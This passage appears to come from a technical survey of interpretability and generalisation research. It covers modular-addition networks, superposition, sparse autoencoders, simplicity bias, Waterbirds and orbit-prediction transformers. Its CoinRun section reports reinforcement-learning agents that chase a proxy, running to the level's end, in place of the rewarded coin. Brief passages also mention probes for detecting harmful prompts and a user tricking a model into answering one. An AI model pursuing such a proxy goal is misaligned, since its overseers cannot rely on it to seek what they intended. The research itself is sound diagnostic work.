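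They also followed the five frequencies through training. At each stage, they measured how well the network did with only those frequencies, and how well it did on the training pairs without them. For the first 1,400 passes, the frequencies played no part, and the network memorised its training pairs. Over the next 8,000 passes, it came to depend on them, although its test loss stayed flat. The test loss dropped only after that, as weight decay removed what remained of the memorised solution. Without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, the networks' test loss never dropped.

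Both parts of the feature-extraction claim hold here. Nobody specified the circles, the input didn't indicate that 5 comes after 4, and the network's success on unseen pairs depends on the features it built. But the unseen pairs came from the same small set as the training pairs, so the experiment doesn't test how the network handles a distribution shift.

### Revisions to the account of the middle layer

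Nanda and colleagues knew the hidden layer's inputs and outputs, but not how units that only add up their inputs and cut off negative values could multiply sines and cosines. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) gives the later explanation mentioned above, in which the layer approximates an integral. The paper studies a related network that adds numbers modulo 59, with its attention fixed so that it can only average the positions of the two numbers.

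The average of two points on a circle lies in the direction halfway between them, at the angle (A + B)/2. The hidden layer therefore has to double the angle. Leaving aside a factor for the length of the average, each unit computes relu(cos((A + B)/2 + φ)), where φ is an offset that differs between units, and contributes to the score of each candidate with weight cos(C + 2φ). With many units and evenly spread offsets, the total approximates

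∫ relu(cos((A + B)/2 + φ)) cos(C + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(A + B − C),

where φ runs over a full turn. Each unit acts like one thin rectangle in an estimate of the area under a curve. In the trained network, the offset in the output weights was almost exactly double the offset in the input, as the formula requires. Yip and colleagues confirmed their results on another 150 transformers, and *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports the same doubling. They could also use the formula to bound the layer's error without running every input, which a list of inputs and outputs can't provide.

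For a while, researchers thought that the two kinds of network had learned different algorithms, a multiplying method they called the "clock" and an averaging method they called the "pizza". Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They found that hidden units in both kinds of network receive the sum of a wave in one number and a wave in the other, which is what averaging produces. They also compared a published example of each kind and found that their geometry was nearly identical. They conclude that the clock method is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice.

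*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general description. Each unit is active for a group of answers that includes the right one, and combining units with several frequencies narrows the groups down to a single answer. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, the only positive whole number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13 is 10. On this view, clocks and pizzas would be two ways to implement the same strategy.

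Throughout these revisions, researchers agreed that the network represents numbers as waves of a few frequencies. They disagreed about how it combines the waves, and partly about the right level of description. It seems easier to identify what a layer represents than the steps of its algorithm. The competing accounts can still lead to different predictions. If a frequency places two numbers on opposite sides of a circle, their average is at the centre and has no direction, so a network that averages gets little information from that frequency. A network that multiplied would not have this problem. Yip and colleagues found that their network compensates with extra waves at twice each key frequency.

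*A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that training a single unit on modular addition doesn't always produce a wave with a single frequency.

A full-sized language model also contains reusable arithmetic. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes research on Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model, which uses one compact mechanism for both ordinary sums and questions such as which month comes six months after August. Researchers had expected separate representations for months and weekdays. The paper argues that finding such a general mechanism is a reason to trust the model on sums it has never seen, as long as the mechanism still controls the answer. An unusual question, for example, might not trigger the mechanism.

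### Superposition

The addition network needed only ten directions, but a language model deals with far more properties than its layers have units. It therefore cannot give each property its own unit, or even a direction at right angles to all the others. Elhage and colleagues proposed that networks instead use superposition, storing features along directions that overlap.

A layer with two units can store three features if their directions are 120° apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature, a later unit multiplies each activation by the matching number in the feature's direction, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with zero.

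| Features present | Activations | Reading of feature 1 | Reading of feature 2 | Reading of feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network recovers a feature perfectly when it is active alone, but two features active at once interfere with each other, and three cancel out. Superposition therefore works well for features that rarely occur together, such as most topics in text.

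Masip and colleagues use a measure of how much of a dimension each feature has to itself. With φᵢ for the direction of feature i and φᵢ·φⱼ for the sum of the products of matching entries, it is

Cᵢ = (φᵢ·φᵢ)² / (the sum of (φᵢ·φⱼ)² over all features j, including i).

In the example, each feature scores 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = ⅔. A feature at right angles to all the others would score 1, and no weighted sum can perfectly read a feature with a lower score.

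Superposition makes networks harder to inspect. In the example, the first unit responds positively to feature 1 and negatively to the other two, so looking at one unit at a time, as Zeiler and Fergus did, would be confusing.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo superposition. It works in four steps:

1. Researchers run a large amount of text through the original network and record the activations x in one layer.
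2. An encoder turns x into a much longer list, z = relu(Wx + b), where W and b are adjustable. In one typical set-up, the list is 32 times as long as x.
3. A decoder tries to rebuild x from a weighted sum of directions, x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + c, where c is a constant list. Each direction dⱼ is a candidate feature, and zⱼ is its strength.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce the average of

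‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …).

The first term measures how badly the decoder rebuilds the activations. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero for any given input. A larger λ makes the description shorter but less accurate. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the strongest features.

This objective does not measure whether the autoencoder's features match the ones the original network uses. In the table, the activations are (0.5, 0.87) when features 1 and 2 are both present. If every direction has length one, rebuilding these activations from d₁ and d₂ gives a penalty of 2λ. If the list also includes the combined direction (0.5, 0.87), the autoencoder can use that direction alone, and the penalty is λ. When two features occur together often enough, learning "1 and 2" as a separate feature can therefore lower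 the objective, as with "red egg" in the earlier example.

There are far too many features to label by hand. According to Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, the largest autoencoder that the AI company Anthropic trained on its Claude 3 Sonnet model had about 34 million features. Researchers instead show a language model passages that activate a feature and ask it to describe the feature. They then test how well a language model can use the description to predict the feature's activity on other text. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), learned features scored higher on this test than the baselines, especially in early layers.

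### Evidence that a direction is a feature

A good description of when a direction is active doesn't show that the network uses the direction for anything. Ronge and colleagues therefore adopt a two-part test that Freiesleben proposed in 2026. The direction has to respond reliably to the concept in the input, and changing the direction has to change the concept's role in the output.

The addition network clearly passes. For language models, the usual evidence is steering, in which researchers fix a feature at a chosen strength and see what the model writes. Ronge and colleagues describe an example from Anthropic, whose researchers asked Claude 3 Sonnet for the best way to get to a grocery store down the street. It normally suggested walking, but with a feature for transit infrastructure fixed at five times its highest recorded value, it suggested walking across the bridge.

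This demonstration is memorable but weaker evidence than the deletions in the addition network. It used only one prompt, and setting a feature to five times its maximum probably puts the network in a state that no ordinary text would produce. The model's behaviour in that state may be a poor guide to what the feature normally does. Ronge and colleagues reproduced the basic steering effect with publicly available autoencoders for Llama 3.1, but it was fragile, and the results depended on the layer, the strength of the push and the context.

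### Whether training created the features

A feature can pass a labelling test even if training did not produce it. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this by applying sparse autoencoders to networks with random weights. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion adjustable numbers. For each model, they compared the trained version with several randomised ones, including the model before its first training step. As a control, they ran the trained model with a fresh random input each time a word appeared, so that no word had a consistent representation.

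In the largest model, the labelling scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The accuracy of the autoencoder's reconstructions didn't clearly distinguish the trained and randomised versions either. Heap and colleagues think this may be because text has the kind of structure that autoencoders detect. Any particular word is rare, and a random network may carry the word's distinctive pattern through to later layers. The autoencoder then finds an easily described feature for that word.

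The features did differ in what they responded to. In the randomised networks, they tended to respond to one word or a few words at every depth. In the trained network, they responded to a wider variety of words in later layers, as expected if training builds more abstract features. A randomised network also predicts text very poorly, so steering has no sensible behaviour to change. These results are a good reason to distrust labelling scores as evidence of learning, but they don't show that trained networks have no learned features.

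Other comparisons have found a clearer advantage for trained networks. Heap and colleagues cite an Anthropic study of one-layer transformers in which the labelling scores distinguished trained networks from random ones, and a chess study in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. In their own experiments, the gap between trained and random networks was also wider for the smaller models.

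In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025), Ge, Shu and colleagues observed more directly how features form during pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict text. They compared copies of a model saved at different stages of pretraining, using a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that learns one shared list of features for several sets of activations. Most features began to form around a particular point, and more complex ones came later. The researchers describe an early phase in which the model mainly learns the statistics of its text, followed by a phase in which it learns features. They also found causal links between the features and the model's performance on tasks.

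Applying a crosscoder to snapshots from different points in training shows that many of the features were absent at the start, which a single snapshot can't show. But a crosscoder is a kind of sparse autoencoder, so the features it finds may not match the network's own.

### Whether the features found are stable

If an autoencoder recovers the features that a network uses, a second autoencoder trained on the same network should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025). They trained autoencoders with the same data and design, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. In one case, autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features across seeds. An older design with the penalty described above was more consistent across seeds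 than a newer one that keeps a fixed number of features active.

The network was identical in every run, so the differences must have come from the autoencoders. This is another case of underspecification, in which many solutions fit about equally well. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise concludes that an autoencoder's functional behaviour doesn't guarantee reproducible features.

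Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested autoencoders on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They created 3,200 feature directions in a 100-dimensional space and added together about 20 of them for each example. When all the features were equally common, three of the four autoencoder designs accounted for about 67% of the variation in the activations, but one of these closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 features. The fourth design, which keeps a fixed number of features for each input, recovered 99.9%.

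In a more realistic version, some features were much more common than others. All four autoencoder designs accounted for about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the best recovered 43%. Almost all the features they found were among the most common. The features they missed also existed by construction.

Korznikov and colleagues then returned to real language models and restricted parts of the autoencoder to random values. Some of these baselines had feature directions that could not move at all, or could move only a little, from their random starting points. They did nearly as well as fully trained autoencoders:

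| Test | Restricted autoencoders | Fully trained autoencoders |
|---|---|---|
| Variation accounted for | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Labelling score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Reading known concepts from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing a chosen fact through its features | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The editing result is perhaps the most worrying, because intervention is supposed to be stronger evidence. Among tens of thousands of directions, some will probably be close enough to a useful one by luck. Korznikov and colleagues suspect that autoencoders often undergo lazy training themselves, improving their fit through small adjustments while their directions stay near where they started.

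The coffee study's title refers to a feature that activates on coffee but also on coffins. A label based on a feature's strongest examples could easily miss a second meaning like this, because the passages given to the language model that writes the label may all be about coffee. The study also found that features with similar themes were hard to tell apart.

### Failures of the network and failures of the tool

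Llama may distinguish coffins from coffee despite the coffin result. The autoencoder might have merged two directions that the network keeps separate, or the label might be too narrow for a feature that responds partly to the letters the words share. If the model writes sensibly about coffins, it must distinguish them from coffee somewhere.

Probes, the small classifiers that researchers train to read a property from a network's activations, can also learn shortcuts from their training examples. If every harmful request in a probe's training data is also rude, the probe may learn to detect rudeness instead of harm. It will then miss polite harmful requests, even if the network represents harm well.

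Retraining the probe on labelled examples of the new kind, and then testing it on further examples, helps to locate the failure.

| Problem on the new inputs | Old probe | Retrained probe | Network's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old probe relied on a shortcut | Fails | Works | Often right |
| The network represents the property, but its later layers can't read it | May work or fail | Works | Often wrong |
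| The network no longer computes the property | Fails | Fails | Often wrong |

The middle row is the case Masip and colleagues describe, in which a feature survives but the layers that use it are no longer aligned with it. The test is limited because a very flexible probe could compute the property from other information in the activations, so simple probes are more informative.

*Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) compares two kinds of probe trained to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. One kind used all of a layer's activations, and the other used only a small number of autoencoder features. The autoencoder probes could do well on new prompts from the same sources as the training data, but they did distinctly worse on prompts from other sources. The probes that used all the activations were almost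 perfect on both.

After the shift, the activations evidently still contained the information in a form that a weighted sum could read. The fault was in the autoencoder's list of features, or in the choice of features from it. A researcher who had tried only the autoencoder probes might have wrongly blamed the network. However, the success of the ordinary probes shows only that the information was available. Someone would have to intervene on the activations to find out whether the model relies on it.

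### Replies and standards for causal claims

Researchers who use sparse autoencoders have accepted some of these criticisms. Ronge and colleagues quote Anthropic researchers who doubted that their features were completely free of mixed meanings, and others at the company who treated automatic labels as hypotheses. One bad feature is a weak objection to the claim that many features are interpretable. Heap and colleagues also allow that autoencoders may describe random networks correctly, since even a random network transforms its inputs.

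The main defence is that the methods are useful. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that concepts found inside a chess program have helped grandmasters improve, that steering can make language models refuse requests, and that probes can predict sentiment accurately. Paulo and Belrose similarly treat the features as a practical way of dividing up the activations rather than a complete list of what the network uses. This defence seems reasonable when the features are used for a purpose that someone has tested. It is much weaker when people use them to predict behaviour in untested situations, because features that work well on familiar text may not correspond to anything that stays fixed when the text changes.

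Joshi and colleagues propose that researchers making a causal claim state the exact quantity they want to know, the interventions they have in mind, and the other explanations that would fit the same evidence. The evidence they need depends on the claim. As in the earlier refusal example, changing the activations supports a stronger claim than reading them does, and a claim about a single case needs even more evidence. Suppose a user has tricked a model into answering a harmful request. To say which change in the activations would have made the model refuse, researchers have to know what would have happened on that same prompt, and the answer may not hold for other prompts.

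By these standards, a sparse autoencoder gives a short description of the activations in its training data, but another description might do just as well. Extra information can sometimes rule out the alternatives. Joshi and colleagues discuss a version that learns from pairs of texts differing in a few respects. Under certain assumptions, it provably recovers the concepts that vary between the texts, though not their order or scale. But if the sentiment of the texts changes only when their topic does, the method can't separate the two, and neither can a probe trained on the same texts.

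## Experiments in which several patterns fit the training data

Texts whose sentiment changes only when their topic does make a network harder to inspect, but experiments can make use of patterns that occur together. Researchers train a network on data in which two or more patterns predict the labels, then test it on inputs where the patterns disagree. Its answers show which pattern it relies on.

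### Equally good solutions

Suppose two cues, each +1 or −1, both match the label in every training example. A linear model computes the score w₁ × cue 1 + w₂ × cue 2. The cues are always equal in training, so the loss has the same slope for both weights, and gradient descent changes them by the same amount at every step. The difference between the weights therefore stays at its random starting value.

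| | Starting weights | Final weights | Score when both cues are +1 | Score when cue 1 is +1 and cue 2 is −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 0.1 and −0.1 | 2.1 and 1.9 | 4 | 0.2 |
| Second run | −0.1 and 0.1 | 1.9 and 2.1 | 4 | −0.2 |

Both runs are perfect on the training distribution, so no test on new samples from it could distinguish them. But they give opposite answers whenever the cues disagree.

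D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, looked for this kind of underspecification in realistic networks. They trained networks repeatedly, changing an arbitrary choice such as the random seed, and compared the results on stress tests. Some measured accuracy separately for subgroups, some used data from a different source, and others changed one aspect of an input and checked how the output responded. Networks with similar ordinary test scores behaved differently on the stress tests in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

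If good training performance had required these networks to use a bad pattern, they should all have failed in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure. It occurs in the earlier example, where cue B is right more often than cue A, so any model that does as well as possible in training has to use cue B. Giving up cue B lowers accuracy on the training distribution, whereas choosing the first run in the table over the second does not.

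### A preference for simple cues

The two runs differ by chance because their cues are equally easy to learn. When one cue is simpler, networks tend to rely on it consistently. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a cue's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes as well as that cue allows. Their simplest cue was a number that is positive for one class and negative for the other, so a single threshold is enough. In their more complex cues, the classes alternated in bands along the number line, so a cue with five bands needs four thresholds.

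In one dataset, each example had one simple cue and 49 complex, five-band cues, and any one of the 50 was enough to classify every example. To find out which cues a trained network used, Shah and colleagues shuffled a cue's values between examples, which removed its connection to the label. Shuffling the simple cue reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while shuffling all 49 complex cues at once made no difference. The result was the same for three types of network, and for a network trained on data with one simple cue and 249 complex ones. The networks could learn the complex cues, because they reached 100% accuracy with them when the simple cue was absent.

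The reason may lie in the first training step. If a cue's five bands are symmetrical about zero, the average product of that cue and the label is zero. A linear model therefore gets no initial signal from the banded cue, but it gets a strong one from the simple cue. By the time a network could use the bands, learning the simple cue may have left little error to correct, as some of the theories of learning order described earlier predict. Shah and colleagues proved a version of this for networks with one hidden layer and a three-band cue. With d inputs, the weights on the simple cue end up roughly √d times as large as those on the three-band cue, which barely move from their starting values.

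The same preference appeared in an experiment with pictures. Each picture in one class had a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car, and each picture in the other had a handwritten 1 above a photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digits. Replacing the vehicles at random did not change the networks' output, even though one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

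When the simple cue and the seven-band cues are all perfect, a network can rely on either kind without losing accuracy on the training distribution. But Shah and colleagues also made the simple cue less reliable, so that it classified only 95% of examples correctly, while each of the seven-band cues was still always right. The networks still used only the simple cue, and scored about 95% on new examples when 100% was possible. Their training accuracy was between 98% and 99.9%, so they had apparently memorised many of the examples that the simple cue got wrong. An extensive search over training settings didn't help. In other experiments on these datasets, neither averaging several networks nor robust training stopped the networks from relying on the simple cue.

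Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found a similar trade-off with a different kind of difficulty. Their inputs were lists of 32 binary digits. The first 16 digits contained an easier cue that could be computed with a weighted sum, and the other 16 contained a harder one that required an exclusive-or calculation. The harder cue matched the label 90% of the time. The network used the harder cue when the easier one was uninformative, but relied on the easier cue instead when it matched the label only 80% of the time. This may be partly because 256 training examples were too few to learn the harder rule well. Shah and colleagues used larger training sets, which rule out that explanation for their results.

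### What makes a cue easy

Counting bands works for artificial numbers, but it's unclear how to count the straight pieces needed to recognise a colour or a shape. Hermann and Lampinen suggest looking at a network before training. They generated pictures of objects with various shapes, colours and textures, and trained probes to read each property from networks with random weights. Colour was the easiest to read, followed by shape and then texture. They then trained networks on pictures in which two of these properties predicted the label perfectly. The networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture, the same order as before training. In some layers, the less favoured property became harder to read than it had been in the untrained network, even though it was a perfect guide to the label. (Networks trained on ordinary photographs often favour texture over shape instead.)

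Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separated two properties of a cue in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*: predictivity, which is how often the cue indicates the right label, and availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. They gave each example a core cue that was right 90% of the time and a shortcut that was right at most as often, and made the shortcut more available by multiplying it by a larger constant. Even the statistically best classifier would make some use of the shortcut, because the two cues were correlated and neither was perfect. The researchers therefore measured how much more a network relied on the shortcut than that classifier did.

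With a large enough difference in scale, networks relied more on the shortcut even though it was less predictive. This excess reliance increased with the number of layers and was greater in networks with nonlinear hidden units than in linear ones. The researchers also drew pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, using the colour of each shape as a cue. An image network relied more on the colour of the larger shape, even when that colour was less predictive.

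In their theory, a wide, lazily trained ReLU network with one hidden layer is more sensitive to the cue with the larger product aμ. Here a is the cue's scale, which measures availability, and μ is the distance of each class's average from zero in standard deviations, which measures predictivity.

| Cue | How often it is right | μ | Scale a | aμ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core cue | 90% | 1.28 | 1 | 1.28 |
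| Shortcut, same scale | 85% | 1.04 | 1 | 1.04 |
| Shortcut, larger scale | 85% | 1.04 | 1.5 | 1.55 |

A shortcut that is right only 60% of the time has a μ of about 0.25, so its scale would need to be about five times the core cue's. Linear networks show no such bias in this analysis. The theory predicts the direction of the bias better than its size, because it replaces the network's kernel with a simpler approximation, and the difference in sensitivity appears only in the ninth derivative of the quantity the researchers study.

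Availability and predictivity may be hard to vary separately in practice. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured the availability of shortcuts in trained networks and found that it rose as their correlation with the label increased.

### Waterbirds

The Waterbirds dataset is closer to ordinary photography than the datasets so far, whose cues were obviously artificial. It combines birds cut from one collection of photographs with backgrounds from another, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Of the 4,795 training pictures, 4,555 (95%) have a matching background, with waterbirds on water or landbirds on land. The other 240 have a mismatched background.

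A classifier that uses only the background is right exactly when the background matches the bird. It therefore scores 95% on pictures with the same mix of matches and mismatches as the training data, 50% on pictures where background and bird are independent, and 0% on mismatched pictures. Average accuracy on the usual mix doesn't show the failure on mismatched pictures, so researchers divide the test pictures into four groups, one for each combination of bird and background, and report the accuracy for the group with the lowest score.

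In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found that an ordinary network had an accuracy of 98.1% on average and 74.9% on the worst group. The network clearly used the background, but it must also have used the bird, or its worst-group accuracy would have been close to zero.

Hermann and colleagues tested whether the network used the background more than it should. They kept the bird's reliability at 99%, varied how often the background matched, and compared the network with a statistically ideal classifier. The network's accuracy on mismatched pictures fell much more steeply than the ideal classifier's as the background became more predictive. Making the bird larger, blanking out parts of the background, or removing the background's colour all improved accuracy on these pictures. This suggests the background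 is easy to use partly because it fills so much of the picture.

Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on several versions of the data. To see what each network had learned about the birds, they tested it on images with the usual backgrounds and on images of birds against plain grey.

| Training pictures | Worst group, usual backgrounds | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
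| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

On grey backgrounds, all four networks recognised the birds about equally well, including the one whose training pictures never showed a bird on the wrong background. The network in the last row had never seen a natural background in this task, so it couldn't have learned from it that water goes with waterbirds. Yet it did about as badly on the usual backgrounds as the network trained on the 95% version. A shortcut may therefore not be the only reason for errors on the mismatched pictures, since unfamiliar clutter around the bird can evidently cause them too.

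### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues found that the network's score for a Waterbirds picture was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. For example, if positive scores mean "waterbird" and a duck contributes +2 while a forest contributes −3, the total is −1 and the network calls the duck a landbird. But the layer below the output still contains the information that the picture shows a duck. If the last layer gave the background features a third of their present weight, the total would be +1 and the network would classify the duck correctly.

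Their method, deep feature reweighting, does this automatically. They train a network in the usual way, then replace its last layer and train only the new layer on a small set of pictures in which all four groups are equally common. The background is uninformative in this set, so relying on it doesn't improve the new layer's predictions. They tried the method on Waterbirds and three other datasets. In one, the task is to recognise blond hair, and only 1% of the pictures show blond men. In another, the task is to decide whether two sentences contradict each other, and words such as "no" and "never" are common in contradictions. In the third, the task is to decide whether an online comment is toxic, and the groups depend on whether the comment mentions characteristics such as gender or religion.

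| Task | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| Blond hair | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| Contradiction | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| Toxic comments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is slightly higher than the 91.4% reported for a leading method that trains the whole network to do well on its worst group. So for the most part, the original network had learned the better feature but given it too little weight. The drop in average accuracy, which counts each group in proportion to its share of the training data, indicates that part of the problem is structural, because the background helps on pictures with the usual mixture of groups and the new layer gives up that help.

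The bird features may have come from ImageNet rather than Waterbirds, because the researchers started with a network already trained on ImageNet. Zeiler and Fergus's ImageNet network had detectors for birds' legs without being trained on Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on pictures with a simple digit in the top half and a harder image in the bottom half, much like Shah and colleagues' digits and vehicles. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of training pictures, a new last layer could classify the harder image almost as well as a network trained on that image alone.

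When the digit always matched the label, the networks got 0% accuracy on the worst group. Retraining the last layer could still recover the harder image if it was another digit or an item of clothing, but this worked much less well for cars and trucks. This qualifies Shah and colleagues' result without contradicting it, because a network can represent a cue that doesn't affect its output. In Hermann and Lampinen's experiment with binary digits, however, probes could read the harder cue reliably only when the network was using it, and retraining the last layer can't recover a feature that the network never learned.

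The method also requires someone to know about the shortcut and collect pictures where it fails. Its success shows that the features remain useful under the shift, as with Zeiler and Fergus's retrained classifiers, but the original network still misclassifies the birds.

### CoinRun

The same ambiguity can affect how a system acts as well as how it labels pictures. In reinforcement learning, a network (the agent) chooses actions, and training adjusts it to collect more of a numerical reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a simple video game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts on the left and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall, so "go to the coin" and "go to the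 right" were equally good strategies.

In testing, the researchers put the coin in a random place that the agent could reach. The agent still avoided the obstacles and enemies, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent kept its skills but behaved as if it were pursuing a different reward. They distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

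Several strategies fit this behaviour, including "go to the wall" and "go to the right". To tell these two apart, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. However, another part of the system, which estimates how much reward is still to come, gave its highest values just before the wall, and its estimates did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was present. The two parts had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin. The agent did seem slightly sensitive to the coin, since it missed it less often than an agent would if the coin were invisible.

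Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and doing so in more levels reduced it further. In those levels, running to the right often earns nothing, so that strategy no longer scores as well as going to the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original failure and found that agents also learned to reach coins anywhere if the training coins were spread over the rightmost 20% of the level.

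A few exceptions are not always enough. Waterbirds has a higher proportion of exceptions, and networks trained on it still use the background. One possible reason is that a network can memorise 240 pictures much more easily than the right moves for many varied levels. The result also depends on the game. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, it went to that corner in testing wherever the cheese was. Varying the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training helped, but the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

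In a second maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, which fits the preference for colour over shape that networks showed on Hermann and Lampinen's pictures. This isn't clearly a mistake, since nothing in training indicated whether colour or shape was supposed to matter.

A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), reports an agent that learned to pursue the coin even though the coin was always on the right in the training levels. The agent kept learning in the test levels, without any information about reward. Levels where the coin was not at the right-hand end gave it evidence that Langosco and colleagues' agents never had, so the result doesn't show that the original training data was enough for an agent to learn to pursue the coin.

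### Planetary orbits

An orbit also has more than one description. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus, which is enough to predict where they will be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force of strength

F = G m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. Newton's law also applies to problems that have nothing to do with ellipses.

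In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested which kind of description a network learns. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems to predict the planets' next positions from their past ones. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the positions.

They then trained the same network further, or fine-tuned it, to output the force on each planet. If it already computed masses, distances and velocities in a usable form, a small amount of data should have been enough. Trained on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. The researchers also fine-tuned it on 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. They did this for five separate samples of solar systems and got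 five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't involve distance. For a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found the correct law every time.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network uses piecemeal rules that work for particular tasks or samples. The poor force predictions support this better than the five formulas do, because a search program returns some formula for any set of numbers. The comparison model also had the advantage of being given the masses. The network had little chance to learn them from the orbits, because a light planet's path hardly depends on its own mass. But this can't fully explain the difference between the two models, because three of the five formulas also leave out the distance, which the network could have worked out from the positions.

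Networks trained on the board game Othello are a clearer case of learning only as much as the task requires. Vafa and colleagues trained networks to predict the next move from the list of earlier moves, and the predicted moves were usually legal. When they fine-tuned one of the networks to output the position of every piece, it often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same moves as the right one. A network doesn't need to distinguish between such boards to predict legal moves.

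*From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a published reply, accepts that the transformer failed to learn Newtonian mechanics but attributes the failure to details of the set-up. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate symbol, like a word. Neighbouring intervals can then have unrelated representations, so the network has to learn from data that they are close together. In the reply, the network predicts the coordinates as continuous numbers instead. Vafa and colleagues had found that this worked less well, but the reply argues that the network also has to learn to tolerate small errors in its inputs.

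The reply's other change is to limit how many past positions the network can use. Networks with a long history learned a Keplerian model based on the shape of the whole orbit, while those with a short one learned a Newtonian model based on forces. This makes sense, because if the time between observations is a short interval h, the next position is approximately

2 × current position − previous position + h² × acceleration,

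and Newton's law gives the acceleration from the current position. Two past positions are enough for this calculation, but they are too few to reveal the whole ellipse by themselves. If the reply is right, transformers can learn the force law from orbits, but only when someone has removed the easier alternative. Vafa and colleagues similarly mention an earlier network that recovered Newton's law of gravitation after its designers had built his laws of motion into it.

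### Limits of artificial tasks

In all these experiments, researchers had to decide in advance what the cues were. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier demonstrations used partly artificial datasets because researchers had no general, rigorous definition of a feature. A digit pasted above a truck is obviously a separate cue, but it is much less clear whether the fur, ears and head outline in an ordinary photograph of a husky are one cue or many.

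The experiments also can't show how often networks rely on shortcuts in practice, or how much accuracy they lose by doing so, because the researchers chose how much the cues differed, and some chose an extreme difference. In one of Hermann and colleagues' main experiments, the scale of the shortcut was 64 times that of the core cue. Shah and colleagues only conjecture that their findings hold more widely. Real data may contain many moderately easy cues that partly agree, and then losing one might do little harm.

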